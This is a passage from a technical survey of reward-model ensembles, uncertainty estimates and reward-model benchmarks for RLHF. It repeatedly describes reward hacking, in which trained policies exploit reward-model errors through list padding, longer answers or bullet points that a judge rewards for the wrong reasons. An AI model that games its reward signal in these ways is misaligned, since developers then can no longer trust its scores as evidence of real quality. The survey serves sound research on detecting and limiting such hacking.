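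Disagreement among the members doesn't measure the shared error that averaging can't remove. Leaving offsets aside, the expected variance among the members' scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which shrinks as their errors become more alike. If every member adds 2 points for a list, their scores are the same as those accurate members would give if lists really were worth 2 points more. Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as human judgments or an answer checker. Differences between members' offsets add to the variance, so disagreement can also be high when the members agree on every score gap.

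Afrin and Shihab then bound the damage from best-of-n sampling. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the score of the selected response exceeds its true quality on average by at most

average offset + √(2v log n),

where v is the variance of the mean's error. Take σ = 1, ρ = 0.5, no offset and 100 responses. The bound is 3.0 for one reward model, 2.4 for five and 2.1 for infinitely many. With about 2,150 responses, the bound for five members is back at 3.0, so heavier sampling can cancel the protection that extra members provide.

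Afrin and Shihab measured an effective size of about 1.5 for four reward models from three model families. As they note, this may be too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, and its mistakes look like errors that all four members share. This distortion can be large. If the reference model's errors were as large as the members' errors, four members with completely independent errors would appear to have an effective size of 1.6.

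Studies of language models acting as judges also find heavy overlap between judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more similar judges would not raise this above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives somewhat higher estimates, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes on RewardBench and a panel of sixteen worth 4.7. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use tasks, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one percentage point, at several times the cost.

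Afrin and Shihab also compared combination rules on 120 school mathematics problems, where they could check answers exactly instead of relying on the yardstick model. Five reward models chose among 32 answers per problem from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time. The mean selected a correct answer to 12 problems, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty to 13 each, and the best single reward model to 9. None of these results differs from the mean's by more than chance could produce. The ensemble did beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. With so few correct answers to find, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for the cautious rules.

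### Ensembles that share most parameters

A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train it and the memory needed to run it. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two designs that use fewer parameters. If the network has M parameters and the final scoring layer has L, a full ensemble of k members has k(M + L). A linear-layer ensemble shares the network and gives each member only its own scoring layer, for a total of M + kL. A LoRA ensemble also gives each member an adapter, a small set of A trainable parameters added to the frozen network, for a total of M + kL + kA.

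Adapters performed poorly on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the shared network on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters and scoring layers on another. With three members based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the LoRA ensemble matched the full ensemble in best-of-n sampling, and both did better than the linear-layer ensemble. After PPO, the LoRA ensemble's policy scored 4.35 on the conversation test MT-Bench and the linear-layer ensemble's scored 4.20, each plus or minus about 0.1. Using the mean of the members' scores worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from it.

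In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues trained one shared network with three scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. In PPO runs evaluated with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, a single reward model led to overoptimization, while the shared network and a full ensemble of three models reached similar gold scores. The shared network also needed only one pass over the training data instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that separate scoring layers provide enough variety. The result could equally mean that the full ensemble also had little variety, since its members all started from the same pretrained model.

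Another option, which *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions in a survey of earlier work, is to average the parameters of several reward models into one. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. All the designs that share a network also lack the variety in pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

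## Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Developers can add an uncertainty estimate to a single reward model instead of training an ensemble. Either approach helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the scores are wrong and separates a lack of training data from real disagreement among people.

### Two reasons to predict 50%

Suppose two ensembles of four reward models both predict, on average, a 50% chance that people prefer response A to response B. In the first ensemble, every member predicts 50%, which means an even split among people over this kind of pair, and more labels would probably not change the prediction. In the second, two members predict 10% and two predict 90%, so the training data don't settle which response people prefer, and more labels would settle it.

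*RewardUQ* uses a standard formula to separate these cases. Count a label as 1 if the labeler picks A and 0 otherwise, and write p for one member's predicted chance of a 1. The variance of the label is then

variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p) across members.

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty and the second measures disagreement among labelers. The total is 0.25 for both ensembles. All of it is labeler disagreement in the first ensemble, while in the second ensemble 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is labeler disagreement.

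When a single Bradley-Terry model gives a 50% chance that one response is preferred to another, that number doesn't show whether people disagree about the responses or the text is unlike the model's training data. The models that Fang and colleagues study also predict a spread for each response, but this doesn't separate the two cases either, because the spread describes how much people's judgments vary and need not grow on unfamiliar text.

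Labels that record only a winner can also hide the difference, so Hahami and colleagues recommend training with the Brier score as the loss, on labels that record confidence, which AI labelers can supply. The usual logarithmic loss also rewards accurate probabilities, so the more detailed labels probably matter more than the change of loss.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty could reduce labeling work through active learning, in which developers request labels only for the examples the model should learn the most from. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take one person about four years of full-time work.

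*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested an ensemble of reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Gleave and Irving copied one small pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random scoring layer, and fine-tuned each copy on a different random half of the data. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated.

For active learning, they repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested a label for one, until they had 4,096 labels. They tested three ways of choosing the pair to label: taking the one with a prediction closest to 50%, taking the one on which the members' predictions varied most, and following the scores of a randomly picked member. None did significantly better than choosing at random. The 50% rule favors pairs that people disagree about, and a single label for such a pair is mostly noise. The variance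 rule should have avoided this problem, but it didn't help either.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the human data, so that they knew the true preference rate for every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach a correlation of 1 with the size of the actual errors, because it gives only the typical size of an error. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the pairs and 3 on the other half, and the estimates match these values exactly. The rank correlation is then only about 0.5. By that standard 0.36 is weak but not worthless, and the failure of active learning is more telling. That failure comes from one narrow task, though, and random choice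 is hard to beat if most pairs are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving mainly suspected that ensemble members built on one pretrained model are too similar, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found a year later.

### Four methods under one protocol

Most later work used one method of estimating uncertainty without comparing it with others. In February 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich released *RewardUQ*, which tests four methods on the same data. Each method gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval from r − k × u to r + k × u.

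- The head ensemble trains 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, and takes the standard deviation of their scores as u. One penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights, so that the heads stay different. Another, borrowed from Eisenstein and colleagues, keeps prompt offsets from inflating the disagreement.
- The adapter ensemble trains eight LoRA adapters, so its members also differ in how they represent the text.
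- The dropout method trains a policy with DPO and computes each response's reward from its probabilities under the new and original policies. It repeats this 20 times, each time switching off a random part of the final internal state, and takes the standard deviation as u.
- The Bayesian linear head trains one linear scoring layer on a frozen network and estimates how far the layer's weights could move while still fitting the labels.

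The Bayesian method needs only one formula. If z is the vector of features in the network's final internal state, then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. H records how much each feature has differed within pairs. If λ = 1 and a feature differed by 1 in each of 100 pairs, independently of all other features, a response with one unit of this feature has an uncertainty of 0.10. If the feature had never differed within a pair, the uncertainty would be 1.

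The exact formula multiplies each pair's contribution by p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. The ETH team leaves out these weights so that updating H with new labels takes little compute. Even if every weight were a quarter, the 0.10 would be 0.20, so the shortcut understates uncertainty about well-covered features by at least about half.

Both responses in a pair share the prompt's topic, so H contains almost no information about it. Uncertainty about the prompt offset therefore widens both responses' intervals. Computing the gap's uncertainty from the difference between the two feature vectors would avoid this, but RewardUQ compares two separate intervals.

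### How RewardUQ scores them

A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. For example, the prediction is confident if the scores are 3 and 0 and each interval extends 1 point either way. The gap then lies between 1 and 5, so the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred lies between 73% and 99%.

To test such bounds, the ETH team groups pairs by their upper bound and checks whether the observed preference rate exceeds it. The expected bound calibration error is the average excess, and rates below the bound count as zero. Extremely wide intervals would therefore have no error at all. To discourage them, the team ranks methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions:

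ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each are confident. If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident on 40 of those and on 4 of the 20 it ranks incorrectly, its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37.

An equally accurate model with zero-width intervals is confident about every comparison and scores 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. The ranking score therefore partly measures pairwise accuracy. When tuning each method, the team first required an expected calibration error below 5% and a bound error below 1%. These limits help, but a model with zero-width intervals would still pass if its ordinary calibration error were below 2%. Giving every response the same uncertainty could also work well, because only comparisons with large score gaps would then count as confident, and those are usually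 more accurate.

### Which choices mattered

The team trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested on the original RewardBench. They started either from general Qwen 3 language models with up to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

No method was best in every setting, and the size and starting point of the network mattered more than the method. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head can't change the features they receive, so they benefited most from starting with a Skywork model. When the starting point was a general Qwen model, the adapter ensemble and the dropout method did better. The Bayesian head ranked first in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. Returns diminished as networks grew, because confident mistakes declined more slowly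 than confident correct predictions increased. Calibration was similar across methods, except that bound error jumped for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Starting from Skywork helps partly because it brings in about 100 to 400 times more preference data. The ranking of methods also depends on interval width, since the team set k to 2 for the head ensemble and the dropout method but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

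RewardUQ doesn't overturn Gleave and Irving's conclusion. Its bounds mostly hold on average, and it identifies better starting points than most earlier work used. But it doesn't measure whether u is higher where the error is larger, and it includes no active learning or policy training. The ETH team left out policy training to judge the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning.

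### A penalty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did use an uncertainty estimate in policy training. They compute it from the reward model's final internal state e:

uncertainty = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all training responses.

This resembles the Bayesian head, but M adds up individual responses, whereas H adds up differences within pairs. Topics that appear often in training therefore count as well covered, and the prompt offset adds little. The drawback is that a feature shared by every training response, such as a polite tone, also counts as well covered, even though no comparison has shown what it is worth. A theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the true score lies within this distance, plus a constant, of the predicted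 score. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice the researchers tune b.

The conference version, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tests the estimate by training a policy without a KL penalty, using a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. It reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two datasets between the estimated uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, and 0.79 and −0.59 for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models.

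These figures look far better than Gleave and Irving's 0.36, but the task is easier. Correlations this high almost certainly describe averages over many responses, collected as training proceeds. The average gap and the average uncertainty both grow during training. The number of training steps would also correlate strongly with the gap, simply because it grows too. An uncertainty estimate can therefore show that a policy has drifted without showing which of its responses are overrated.

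Their training method, AdvPO, uses the estimate for the policy as a whole. Of all the scoring layers that are plausible given the data, it assumes the one that is worst for the current policy. The policy's average reward then falls by

b × √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average internal state of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. If some responses are longer than the references and others are equally shorter, the differences cancel and there is no penalty. Penalizing each response separately would lower the reward for both kinds. AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic, and it mainly discourages the whole policy from drifting in one unfamiliar direction.

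In the gold-reward test, ordinary PPO overoptimized, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared responses from the policies trained with those models. They used GPT-4 to judge each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when the two judgments conflicted.

| AdvPO's opponent | Assistant answers: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
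|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Penalty from an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60% / 33% |

PPO with reference responses is the fairest baseline for AdvPO, because both use references. AdvPO's lead over it is not statistically significant on the 200 answers or the 100 summaries alone, but it is when the two are combined. Checkpoint selection also favored AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward, which may already have been overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. Some of AdvPO's gain may therefore come from stopping at a better time.

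Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning helps penalties on individual responses in a similar way, because adjusting the penalty strength can compensate for variances that are too large or too small overall. Tuning can't correct variances that are high for the wrong responses.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to turn a model's outputs into intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate. In June 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, proposed it for GRPO. Their reward model learns from ratings, so comparisons play no part. For each response it predicts several quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into bands that should be equally likely to contain it. The median serves as the score. Calibration has three steps:

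1. For each held-out response, find the smallest number m such that the narrowest block of m neighboring bands contains the actual rating.
2. Choose the m that is large enough for about 90% of the held-out responses.
3. Give each new response the narrowest block of that many bands as its interval.

With 99 held-out responses, the second step picks the 90th smallest m. If a new response comes from the same source, its m is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so its interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor reward model, though its intervals will be wide.

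The 90% guarantee is an average over responses, so coverage could be 95% on the easiest four-fifths of prompts and 70% on the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every response, but only if the amount of data grows without limit and the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles.

Policy training undermines the guarantee because the policy's new responses no longer come from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose 5% of held-out responses are padded with lists, and the intervals cover 40% of the ratings for those responses and 92.6% of the ratings for the rest, for an average of 90%. If training raises the share of padded responses to half, coverage drops to 66% even though the reward model hasn't changed. Such a shift is likely because training favors responses that the reward model overrates. Nobody rates the new responses, so the loss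 of coverage goes unnoticed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest recalibrating during training, which would require new ratings.

To use the intervals in GRPO, they convert each width into a noise variance and subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores. What remains is the signal variance. They divide each score's distance from the group mean by the signal's standard deviation and multiply the result by

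signal variance / (signal variance + the response's noise variance).

Suppose the scores in a group of four have a variance of 5, and the noise variances are 1, 1, 1 and 9. The average noise variance is 3, so the signal variance is 5 − 3 = 2. The three reliable responses each get a weight of 0.67, and the unreliable one gets 0.18. If the scores in a group vary less than the estimated noise, the group produces almost no update, which would keep GRPO from magnifying near ties.

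The conversion has two flaws. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but only half the width equals 1.645 standard deviations, so the noise variance is four times too large. The more fundamental flaw is that the width reflects how much ratings vary, including disagreement among raters. The method therefore reduces the weight of a response that divides raters, even if the reward model predicts its median rating perfectly. An unfamiliar response can also keep its full weight if the network predicts a narrow range.

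The experiments test only how well the method predicts ratings. The model explained 54% of the variation in HelpSteer helpfulness ratings on the half of test responses where its intervals were narrowest. The best competing method explained 53% on its own most certain half, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on a random half. The abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves testing that claim to future work.

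### When conservative training backfired

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. Caution here means a high DPO penalty coefficient β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. It does not involve an uncertainty penalty. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on fixed preference data, with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

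To measure hacking, they divided the reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amounts by which the first ratio exceeded the second. The total rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. All the models came from one family. The same β set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the effect may not come from the first stage alone. The measure is doubtful because the zero of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. A reward that rises from 0.1 to 1.1 becomes 11 times as large, but if 10 is added to every score, the same rise is about 10%. By this measure, accuracy was ahead of the reward for most of the training. In the least conservative run, its lead reached three million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant.

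Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a high β narrowing the range of responses, which they say makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three policies' outputs were almost equally random before online training, scoring 0.81 to 0.82 on their entropy measure. In their appendix, they also derive that entropy rises with β, the opposite of what their explanation requires.

They found that as β increased, the policy's responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models' disagreement about those responses grew from 1.80 to 2.09. A penalty based on distance from the training data would therefore have penalized the policy with the highest β least, while a penalty based on ensemble disagreement would have penalized it most.

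## Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on a benchmark, because training a policy with every candidate would cost too much. Since 2024, several teams have tested this shortcut by training policies with different reward models and comparing the policies' performance with the reward models' benchmark scores.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

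Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct. All ten learned from the same preference data, but with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn then served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was how often it ranked pairs of responses from RewardBench as the gold model did. To measure how well it trained a policy, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

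(gold score after optimizing the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold reward − starting gold score).

If optimizing the gold reward raises the gold score by 2 and optimizing the proxy raises it by 1.5, the result is 0.75.

Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, partly because reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. These correlations are still fairly high compared with later ones, and the design favored high correlations. The ten reward models differed only in label noise, while those a developer chooses between also differ in their base networks, training data and the kinds of mistakes they make. Because the 90 combinations come from only ten models, they amount to much less than 90 independent observations.

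The choice of test pairs changed how well accuracy predicted the outcome. Wen and colleagues sorted several responses to each prompt by gold score, then built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n sampling, the most predictive test sets paired a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, the most predictive sets paired a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO optimizes harder and the reward model has to rank good responses correctly for longer. Drawing the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently help.

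How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the prompts. In best-of-n sampling, results on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding pairs. In PPO, even accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with mathematics results, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

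Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Expected calibration error was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. But this was a poor test of calibration, because best-of-n sampling ignores the size of score gaps and the PPO runs had no KL penalty, whose effective strength at a given β depends on the scale of the scores. Calibration might predict more in training with a penalty, which Wen and colleagues didn't try.

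They also worked out what accuracy should reveal if a reward model's score were simply true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let s be the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. It is also the share of a selected response's score that reflects real quality, as in the best-of-100 example. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it has a simple exact form:

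accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to s = 0.5, and 85% corresponds to s = 0.79. Under these assumptions, accuracy would be enough to predict the quality of the selected responses, but it wasn't in the experiment. The gold score hardly fell under heavy best-of-n sampling when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but with a gold model trained with 15% of labels flipped, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the errors therefore seem to depend on quality in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

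### When a less accurate reward model works better

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train small T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping reward model training at different points, from 2 steps to several thousand.

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
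|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three T5 sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards that suit the task better.

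The evidence for a paradox is weak. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of 20 reward models would produce the best policy only one time in 20. By chance, the best policy would usually come from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the accuracy ranking. The most accurate reward models were right only 69% to 77% of the time, so the experiment can't show what happens at high accuracy. The answers were scored by automated judges, which were barely more accurate than the best reward models in the test.

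The explanation doesn't fit all three tasks either. The reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

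Experiments with generative judges provide some independent evidence that a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges but usually trained worse policies. They also tested judges from different stages of training, and some from the middle of training produced better policies than the finished, more accurate judge. In another experiment, they compared a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge before and after training, which raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The trained judge's policy reached a much higher peak before it declined, but the untrained judge's policy was 41 Elo points better at the end, so which judge looks better depends on when policy training stops.

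*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* explains how a mistake by the reward model could help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy that assigns each response a number, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. In the simplest version, training changes a response's logit at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

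A reward model's mistake can lower its accuracy but speed up the policy's progress toward an excellent response. Suppose the policy gives a mediocre response 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. Their rewards are 0.5 and 1, and all other responses get 0, so the average reward is 0.16. The mediocre response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the excellent response's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008, so training mostly makes the mediocre response more common. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01. The mediocre response's logit then shrinks slightly, while the excellent response's grows faster than before, at 0.0099.

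Shang and colleagues prove that reward model errors can make a policy stall around mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. They show that two other kinds of error do little damage: wrong scores for responses that the policy almost never produces, and wrong scores that are still below the policy's starting average. Pairwise accuracy counts these errors as heavily as ones that misdirect training. When Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy for how harmful each wrong ranking would be, it usually correlated better with the results of RLHF on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, although the correlation was still weak in some cases. The adjustment depends on the starting policy, so the same reward model can get different ratings for different policies.

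### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

All of these experiments used a model as the judge, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judges. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, with votes by Chatbot Arena users. The other contains 2,555 questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and 32 responses to each.

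To find out which scores on this benchmark predict a good policy, they chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all the responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and one from a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected response. The drawn rank was the same for every reward model.
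3. Frick and colleagues trained one policy on each reward model's pairs, using DPO.
4. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies and three untrained Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
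| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, therefore brought no measurable improvement. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which implies that users would prefer it to the worst 56% of the time.

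Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. Frick and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the scores. It rose to 0.80 when they rated each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average, which would make sense if a policy exploits whatever its reward model judges least accurately. On the questions with checkable answers, accuracy and a related measure of how well a reward model's scores separate right from wrong answers also predicted the human ranking, and mathematics was the most useful subject. Measures based on best-of-n sampling were less informative, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human ranking.

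Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models by the quality of their answers, then measured how closely that ranking matched the human one. These measures had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy. A reward model can rank language models well and still misjudge individual answers. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking had the best agreement with the human one of the nine reward models, at 0.95, but its accuracy on individual pairs was the worst of the nine, at 57%. Averaging over thousands of answers hides mistakes that matter when the reward model has to choose among 16 answers to one prompt.

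The same data allow a rough check on calibration. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' summary of their own benchmark, lists all the scores for hard prompts. On those prompts, the correlation with the Arena scores is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.07 for the Brier score. But the Brier score here measures predictions about which language model is better overall, so it is weak evidence about score gaps between individual responses. The experiment couldn't have shown the value of calibrated gaps in any case, because the training pairs depended only on the order of the scores.

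Nine reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt category, so the best of them probably look better than they would on nine new reward models. They chose only models with high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little, which made it hard to predict anything from them. They also warn that DPO on a fixed set of responses carries less risk of overoptimization than PPO, so other measures might matter more with PPO.

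*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, also found that RewardBench scores generally tracked reward model quality but didn't reliably identify the best model. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, trained the best policy, while policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter one tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. Size doesn't reliably identify the best reward model either, since the 340-billion-parameter model came last in the Arena test.

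### Best-of-n sampling, PPO and lineage

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, made a much larger comparison and introduced the benchmark that Thies and colleagues later used to test calibration. It first tested best-of-n sampling. For each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, it generated 16 responses and selected the one that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses selected was 0.87. Scores in the factuality category predicted that quality best.

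This estimate is by far the most precise of its kind because it covers 113 reward models, although many were variants that Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They also chose a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses. Stronger models gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference, which made the results less informative.

For PPO, they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The table groups the reward models by whether they have the same lineage as the policy and whether they have matching prompts. A reward model has the same lineage if it started from a Tulu model, and matching prompts if its preference data included the collection the PPO prompts came from.

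| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage, matching prompts | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Among the nine well-matched reward models, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. Across all 17 models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but it comes mainly from the three deliberately bad models, which Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels. Without them,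 the correlation is −0.72. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to identify a very bad reward model, but not to choose the best of several decent ones. Other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, showed much the same pattern on these models.

The reward models counted as having a different lineage started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pretrained Llama network and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, so one badly chosen penalty doesn't explain it.

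The PPO results don't establish why lineage matters. In a separate test, reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. This preference could affect which changes in the policy's writing are rewarded, but it is small, and nobody has shown that it causes the PPO results. Another possible explanation is that a reward model is more reliable on responses like those its base network learned to write.

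The Arena experiment suggests that lineage doesn't always matter. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different family of language models, yet it trained the third-best of the nine Llama policies. In that experiment, the reward models scored only responses from the starting policy. In PPO they also score whatever the policy produces later, so a mismatch has more time to harm the policy. The RewardBench 2 experiment doesn't show how general the effect is, because it included only three mismatched reward models, all built on one base model. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

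### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some generative judges explain their verdicts, and those explanations can be measured too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, for example 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. But when each judge was used to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse even as its reward rose.

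Lai and colleagues then looked at the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained by this judge would learn to write bullet points. They call such a case spurious correctness, and define three measures:

- **Label accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict is right.
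- **Spurious correctness** is the share of those right verdicts whose stated reasons miss the decisive difference between the responses.
- **F-Score** is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right, or label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

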